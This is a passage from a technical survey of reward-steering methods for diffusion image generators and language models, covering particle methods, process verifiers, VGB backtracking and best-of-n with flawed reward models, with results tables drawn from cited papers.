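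*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa et al., 2026) proves that all K resampled particles become copies of the best one as λ grows. It also measures the loss of variety in batches of four images from FLUX.1-dev, using DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look. DAS and VASR are two more recent particle methods.

| Method | Average reward (HPSv3) | Average DreamSim distance |
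|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.65 | 0.663 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 10.07 | 0.306 |
| VASR | 10.17 | 0.053 |
| DAS | 10.26 | 0.059 |

Collapse can also make the best image worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, ran a particle method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the DDIM sampler. The best of four particles had an average ImageReward of 0.636, compared with 0.682 for the best of four independent samples. This is probably because DDIM usually adds no fresh noise, and without it copied particles stay identical to the end. With a sampler that adds noise, the particle method scored higher than best-of-4, 0.826 compared with 0.742.

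A correct average can hide a loss of diversity. *RNE* (He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) takes a model of a small molecule at 800 kelvin and samples it at 300 kelvin, which amounts to a tilt with the log-density as the reward. Rescaling the score without weights gave an energy distribution at a total variation distance of 0.79 from the correct one. Weighting and resampling, with the best settings found, reduced this to 0.03. But the Wasserstein distance between generated and true molecules rose from 0.17 to 0.25, mainly because resampling reduces diversity.

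### Which errors more particles remove

The convergence theorem of Wu and colleagues applies in the limit of infinitely many particles. For a finite number M, *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that the random error added at each step is of order 1/√M if certain moments are finite, so halving the error takes four times as many particles. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds the remaining bias in total variation by a constant divided by the number of particles. The constant depends on how the particles advance. Simple steps take little computation but may require many particles, while nearly optimal steps may require only one but are hard to compute.

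*SMCEvolve* gives a more optimistic bound, in which the budget grows roughly in proportion to λΔ instead of exponentially. For λ = 10 and a reward range Δ of 4, the factor is 40 instead of about 10¹⁷. The bound relies on an assumption about the kernel that moves the particles. Gupta and colleagues' hardness result implies that any such assumption must fail in some cases if one-way functions exist.

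Using more particles does not remove every error. *BayesFP* (2026) lists four that remain: finite step size, approximate scores, terms left out of the weights, and a wrong starting distribution. Each changes the distribution the particles converge to.

Correct weights remove the bias of DPS and of look-ahead guidance, as long as some guided particles reach every region that matters. They can also correct the choice between modes when look-ahead gradients are zero, because a yes-or-no reward still weights particles differently. The number of particles needed depends on how early in sampling the difference between modes can be detected. If the better mode has probability 1/1000 and can't be detected from noisy points, a particle method needs about as many particles as rejection sampling needs draws.

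Particle weights correct the distortion from classifier-free guidance only if they account for the guidance. The formulas of He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues can do this because they cover the product of powers that guidance nominally targets. Singhal and colleagues apply classifier-free guidance at its default strength and treat the guided model as the base, so their method reweights outputs that guidance has already distorted.

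Particles that advance without guidance also keep the network close to its training inputs, but no selection method protects against a flawed reward.

### Joining selection with guidance

Guidance can move every candidate toward higher reward, so selection needs fewer candidates. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) adds reward gradients to four parallel generations and selects among them every five steps. With a model of aesthetic quality as the reward, the paper reports scores relative to plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. It measures divergence as the CMMD between a method's images and the base model's.

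| Method | Reward | Divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among 4 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 22 |
| Selection among 40 | 1.19 | 1.92 | 180 |
| Selection among 4, with gradients | 1.60 | 3.24 | 37 |

The hybrid is faster than selecting among 40 candidates and achieves a much higher reward, but it moves much farther from the base model. It has no weights to correct for the gradients, so nothing in the method makes it approach the tilted distribution.

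In Best-of-N Guidance, Kim and colleagues evaluate the reward at each particle's denoised image at chosen steps and find the best image. They push every other particle toward it by adding a multiple of the difference between the two denoised images to that particle's score. This requires no reward gradients or copying of particles, and it reuses network outputs that the sampler already has. The table gives averages over all four images generated per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. LiDAR is a method that generates its look-ahead samples in advance.

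| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds for 4 images | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Best 4 of 5 | 0.180 | 0.453 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Universal Guidance (gradients) | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 | 28.2 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Universal Guidance raised ImageReward but weakened the match between images and prompts, a sign of reward hacking. Best-of-N Guidance improved both and took 14 per cent more time than plain sampling. It helped less with stronger models. On the larger SDXL, Best-of-N Guidance scored 1.259 when Kim and colleagues kept only the best of four images, compared with 1.228 for best-of-4 alone and 1.264 for the particle method.

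The push is provably the limit, as λ grows, of an estimate of exact guidance that uses the particles' denoised images as its samples. But each denoised image is an average over possible outputs, and in the large-λ limit the estimate follows only the best of these images. The method therefore searches for high-reward images rather than sampling the tilted distribution at any chosen λ. Users also have to find the right steps for applying the push in each model, because early denoised images are too vague to guide the other particles and the layout has already settled in later ones.

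Zhai and colleagues' method, SatisDive, addresses the loss of variety directly. It uses gradients to raise the rewards of the weaker images in a batch and to make the better ones differ more from one another. Late in sampling, it replaces any image whose reward is still low with a copy of a better one. On the image generator SANA-1.6B, the worst of four images averaged an ImageReward of 1.29, compared with 1.06 for Feynman–Kac steering, and the DreamSim distance was 0.59 instead of 0.25. Feynman–Kac steering scored higher on HPSv3, a preference model that had not been used to steer the images, at 7.98 to 7.74. SatisDive also has a different target, a batch in which every image exceeds a minimum reward and the images differ enough from one another. Rejection sampling could draw such batches exactly, but if half of the base model's images meet the minimum, only one in 16 batches of four would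 meet the reward requirement, even before the images are checked for variety.

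## Reward steering of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and people steer it for the same reasons they steer an image generator. They may want a correct proof, a program that passes its tests, or a reply that readers prefer. The usual target is again the tilted distribution. The unfinished output is a prefix, the tokens written so far, instead of a noisy image.

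### The value of a prefix

Let p be the base distribution over texts of H tokens. The value of a prefix is the average exponentiated reward of its completions:

V(y₁…y_h) = E_p[exp(λ r(Y)) | Y begins with y₁…y_h].

Adding up the tilted probabilities of all texts that begin with a given prefix gives p(prefix) V(prefix)/Z_λ. Dividing this expression for a prefix with one more token by the expression for the prefix itself gives the exact next-token rule:

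p_λ(next token | prefix) = p(next token | prefix) × V(prefix + next token) / V(prefix).

This rule is again the Doob h-transform, with V in place of h_σ. Because the vocabulary is finite, the sampler can apply the rule directly, without a gradient. The rule also works for yes-or-no requirements if V is the probability that the base model's completion of the prefix meets the requirement.

Suppose a string of two random bits must contain at least one 0. The prefix 0 has value 1 and the prefix 1 has value ½, so the exact rule starts with 0 two thirds of the time, and each of the valid strings 00, 01 and 10 has probability 1/3. Tokenwise rejection, a cruder method, redraws a token only if it makes a valid ending impossible. It accepts either first bit, so it returns the string 10 half of the time. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025)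 uses longer strings of this kind to show that tokenwise rejection misses the target distribution even with a perfect check on every prefix.

### How much a process verifier can save

Exact values are usually too hard to compute, so practitioners train a process verifier, a model that scores unfinished text by how well it is likely to end. Botta and colleagues study an idealised verifier that determines whether a prefix can still be extended to meet a constraint. They count calls to the language model, each of which returns one token.

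Tokenwise rejection can take exponentially fewer model calls than drawing whole strings until one is acceptable. If the model writes D random bits and only the string of D zeros is acceptable, drawing whole strings takes 2^D · D calls on average. Tokenwise rejection takes 2D, because each position needs two attempts on average. At D = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) explains this gap more generally. The compute needed for rejection sampling depends on how much steering raises the probability of whatever is accepted or rejected, whether a whole text or a single token. If steering at most doubles each token's probability, it can still make a text of H tokens 2^H times as likely.

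Botta and colleagues also prove that generation can be intractable without a process verifier. In one construction, the model writes D − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the sum odd, except after one hidden string, where it makes the sum even. The task is to find a string with an even sum that the model can produce. Only the hidden string leads to one, and shorter prefixes give no information about it. The paper states a lower bound of 2^(D−1) calls, although trying the strings in random order takes about half as many on average. A verifier that checks only the constraint wouldn't help, since any unfinished string can be extended to one with an even sum. A useful verifier would also have to account for what the model can produce, as the value V does.

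The other construction uses a uniform model and the knapsack problem of deciding whether some of the given integers add up to a given total. Generating a valid string is NP-hard, but a perfect process verifier makes it easy, with at most two checks per position. Such a verifier must be hard to compute, because its output for the empty prefix shows whether a solution exists. The theorems therefore show how useful a good verifier would be, but leave open whether anyone can train one.

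### How small errors compound

A learned verifier gives an estimate V̂ instead of V. Rohatgi and colleagues show that using V̂ in the next-token rule can fail badly even if every estimate is nearly right. In their example, the base model writes a, b and c with equal probability and the reward forbids c, so all strings of a's and b's should be equally likely. Suppose V̂ is correct except that it is 5 per cent too high whenever the last token is a. The sampler is then 1.05 times as likely to choose a as b at every position. After 100 tokens, the string of all a's is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely as the string of all b's.

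That ratio compares the two most extreme strings. Typical strings contain similar numbers of a's and b's, and the total variation distance from the target is only about 0.10. But the distance grows roughly like the error times √H until it saturates, reaching about 0.78 at 10,000 tokens.

The errors compound because the rule renormalises at every step. If the value of each prefix equalled the average value of its one-token extensions, each step would divide by the value that the previous step had multiplied by. The intermediate values would cancel, leaving only the error in the final value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that verifiers with this consistency property do not amplify errors. Training a network separately on each prefix does not enforce this consistency.

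The other example is a verifier that lags by one token. The base model generates random bits, while in the target distribution each bit is 1 with probability 0.73. The verifier scores each prefix as if its last bit were missing. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but both choices of the next bit get the same estimate, so the sampler reproduces the base distribution. The scores do contain useful information, but it arrives one token late, when the sampler could use it only by deleting a token.

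### Deleting tokens at random

Botta and colleagues had already tried deletion as a heuristic. When a learned verifier rejects a prefix, their method erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and continues. They tested it on a small model trained to write balanced brackets, using prefixes after which the model had made errors. Completions were correct 33 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling and 92 per cent with up to four deletions of six tokens each. The method has no guarantee about the distribution of its outputs, and the user has to choose how often and how far to go back.

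VGB, the algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, chooses deletions at random with probabilities that follow from the values. It treats all prefixes as a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete texts at the leaves, and walks on this tree as follows:

1. Start with the empty text.
2. With probability ½, stay put for this step.
3. Otherwise, give weight V̂(current prefix) to deleting the last token, and weight p(token | current prefix) × V̂(current prefix + token) to adding each possible token.
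4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. The empty text allows only additions, and a complete text allows only a deletion.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

For complete texts, V̂ equals the exponentiated reward exactly. The pauses in step 2 prevent the walk from alternating forever between even and odd lengths.

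This works because the link between a prefix u and its extension ua has the same weight, p(ua) V̂(ua), in both directions. Multiplying the weight of adding a at u by p(u), the base probability of the prefix, gives this value, as does multiplying the weight of the deletion at ua by p(ua). In the long run, the walk therefore crosses each link equally often in both directions and visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete text y has a single link, with weight p(y) exp(λ r(y)), so the walk visits complete texts in exactly the tilted proportions, however inaccurate the verifier is on unfinished ones.

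In the two-bit example, let V̂ be 1 for both one-bit prefixes, which is wrong for the prefix 1. When the walk moves from the prefix 1, it deletes the bit two times in three, compared with one time in two from the prefix 0. These extra deletions compensate for starting with 1 too often, so the three valid strings are equally likely.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Errors in V̂ can't change the long-run proportions, but they can slow the walk. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is within a factor 1 + ε of V at every prefix, about

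H² (1+ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, bring the distribution of complete texts within total variation δ of the tilted distribution. A verifier that is off by a factor of two everywhere multiplies this bound by 16, instead of by a number that grows exponentially with H.

A run ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H), where H is the text's length in tokens, so the total number of steps is of order H³. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts lowers this to order H². For 100 tokens, that is still on the order of 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for the exact next-token rule. Each step also evaluates the verifier on every possible next token or, for a large vocabulary, on a sample of them.

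The walk generalises one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Theirs samples almost uniformly from the solutions of a constraint problem, given only approximate counts of the solutions that extend each partial assignment. This corresponds to a uniform base distribution and a yes-or-no reward, with V proportional to the count. Earlier methods amplified the counting errors, as the next-token rule does. The proof for VGB also follows theirs, by showing that the tree has no bottleneck that could trap the walk.

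The assumption about V̂ is demanding because it covers every prefix. A second theorem requires only that the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ be close to 1 on average over prefixes from the tilted distribution, and it doesn't need the exact reward, but its conclusion is much weaker. After about H⁵(1+ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, VGB returns each text with at least δ/(48H(1+ε)²) times its correct probability, except for a set of texts with total probability at most δ under the tilted distribution. With H = 100, δ = 0.1 and a perfect verifier (ε = 0), this guaranteed minimum is 1/48,000 of the correct probability.

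Standard training may not meet even this condition. Developers usually fit a verifier by completing prefixes with the base model and regressing on the completions' rewards. This controls the average error over base model samples. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where that error is tiny but the verifier contains no useful information about the texts that matter, because the base model almost never produces their prefixes. Diffusion steering has the same problem when it gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

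### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues also used balanced brackets. They took one unusual prefix that the language model rarely completed correctly, trained a verifier on 10,000 completions, and drew 3,000 completions with each method. Blockwise best-of-n draws several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats.

| Method | Correct (per cent) | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
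|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8 | 43 | 17 |
| Next-token rule with V̂ | 58.0 | 132 | 17 |
| Blockwise best-of-8, 1 token | 97.5 | 18 | 136 |
| Blockwise best-of-32, 8 tokens | 89.9 | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2 | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4 | 120 | 78 |

VGB's completions are varied and highly accurate, whereas blockwise best-of-n achieves high accuracy by repeating a few completions. The momentum version of VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

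On 12 such prefixes, they measured how far the positions of opening brackets departed from the correct distribution, this time using exact rewards for complete strings. VGB had a smaller error than the next-token rule on every prefix, with average errors of 0.25 and 0.39 respectively. The momentum version did no better than the next-token rule. The target can also be sampled exactly by drawing whole strings from the base model until one is valid. This took about 600 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB. The reduction in steps is modest because the completions are only 17 tokens long.

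The results with an ordinary language model are mixed. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in their length distribution from 92 to 70, but the number of distinct test cases hardly changed. In another test, the model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. Here V̂ was a simple formula that assumed a fixed chance of failure per remaining token. GPT-4o-mini preferred VGB's sentences to those of tokenwise rejection over a broad range of assumed failure rates.

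All these experiments stop the walk at the first complete text, a case the theorem does not cover. In the two-bit example, this shortcut returns 10 with probability 0.40, which is closer to the correct 0.33 than tokenwise rejection's 0.50.

### Particles and other successors

VGB has to take its steps one after another. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse particle methods, which extend many prefixes in parallel. Suppose steering makes no token more than C times as likely, and let χ² measure the average squared error of the verifier's implied distribution over prefixes. With N particles, the total variation error is at most

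H √(C(1 + χ²)/N).

This requires accuracy only on average and, unlike VGB's average-case theorem, bounds the error directly. The parallel running time is proportional to H instead of H². But the bound requires many particles. With H = 100, C = 2 and a perfect verifier, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes two million particles.

Part of that overhead is unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues prove that the standard particle method needs at least about √H particles even with a perfect verifier, when the exact next-token rule needs only one. Replacing the resampling step with rejection sampling removes this requirement. With an imperfect verifier, any particle method that doesn't look ahead still needs a number of particles that grows slowly with H.

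On the mathematics benchmark Math500, using 32 particles gave higher accuracy than best-of-32 on most problems. However, verifiers that were farther from the true values by the theory's measure often gave higher accuracy. The theory predicted sampling error well in controlled tests, so this is probably because sampling the target accurately is a different goal from answering correctly.

Other work extends backtracking beyond left-to-right text. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that reveal hidden tokens in any order, where going back means hiding a token again. The walk can also start from a finished text and repair it. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies backtracking to continuous outputs such as images and, under stated assumptions, preserves the exact tilted target despite verifier errors. Those errors can still slow the walk, and the compute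 used to run the verifier can cancel the gains when little compute is available. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) places VGB in a wider class of random processes that can return to earlier states.

### Best-of-n with a flawed reward model

VGB's main guarantee assumes the exact reward for complete texts. For many tasks this reward is unavailable, so a learned reward model r̂ is used in place of the true reward r. Best-of-n then tends to select outputs that r̂ scores too highly. Suppose one output in ten is correct and scores 0.9, one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1 by mistake, and the rest score 0. With n = 50,000, best-of-n returns a worthless output about 99% of the time.

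| n | Returns a correct output (per cent) | Returns the overrated output (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 63.2 |

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out this trade-off in general. They compare the method with some better distribution q, and write ε² for the mean squared error of r̂ over base outputs. The coverage coefficient C is the average of q(y)/p(y) over outputs y from q. It is small if the base model already produces q's outputs fairly often. If q is the base distribution restricted to correct answers and these make up a tenth of base outputs, C is 10.

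Coverage limits every method that draws outputs from the base model and scores them with r̂. For any such method and any achievable C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where its average true reward falls short of q's by at least ¼ε√C, however many outputs it draws. For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most of the order of

R C log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term reflects the risk that no good output is among the n draws. The second follows from the fact that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely. The mean squared error of r̂ on the chosen output can therefore rise from ε² to as much as nε². The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and for some problems no choice of n does better. At ε = 0.01, ignoring the other factors, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01.

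The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the target. It gives each output the probability

p(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where the user chooses β, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the average estimated reward minus β times a χ² divergence from p, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. To sample from it, the algorithm draws n outputs, estimates c from their scores, and applies rejection sampling. The weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially, so about R/β draws are enough up to a logarithmic factor.

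In the example above with β = 0.05, c is about 0.40. A correct output has probability 99.9 per cent, the overrated one has 0.1 per cent, and rejection sampling needs about 12 draws on average. Increasing n makes the sampler more accurate without making the overrated output more likely. With β of order ε/√C, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant. Users know neither ε nor C, so they still have to tune β.

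Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single draw, while the remedy raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the remedy by 12.4 per cent. The comparison favours the remedy because they report it at its best β but fix n for best-of-n. Many of the differences on other tasks are not significant, which they suspect is because answers are simply right or wrong. The largest value of q(y)/p(y) then equals its average, so in theory best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal.

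### Prefix verifiers and score oracles

A process verifier supplies information about the reward, while a score oracle describes only the base distribution. In the PARTITION problem, for example, the exact score for random signs has a closed form but doesn't help find an even split. If a verifier could estimate, even to within a factor of two, what fraction of a prefix's completions split the list evenly, VGB would find a solution in polynomial time, so estimating that fraction must be NP-hard.

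The diffusion counterpart of a process verifier is a network trained to estimate h_σ, and the estimate must be accurate in both value and slope. VGB uses only values, and it corrects errors in them through deletions.

A score oracle can also make it possible to sample efficiently when next-token probabilities can't. Suppose a model writes d − 1 random signs, followed by +1 if they match a hidden string and −1 otherwise, and let the reward be a large multiple of the last sign. This reward is linear, and almost all of the tilted distribution lies on the hidden string. An algorithm that can only query next-token probabilities has to search for the string, which takes about 2^(d−2) attempts on average. With exact scores, the linear-tilt sampler takes polynomial time. Its shifted-input rule evaluates the denoiser at a point whose last coordinate is very large, where the denoiser's average is close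 to the hidden string.

For linear rewards, the denoisers of the base and tilted distributions can be easily related to each other. Rohatgi and colleagues had written in 2025 that the two "cannot be easily related to each other", and three of them showed the linear case a few months later. But the advantage in this example depends on exact scores. The hidden string would almost certainly never appear in a network's training samples, so the network could not learn the scores that reveal it.
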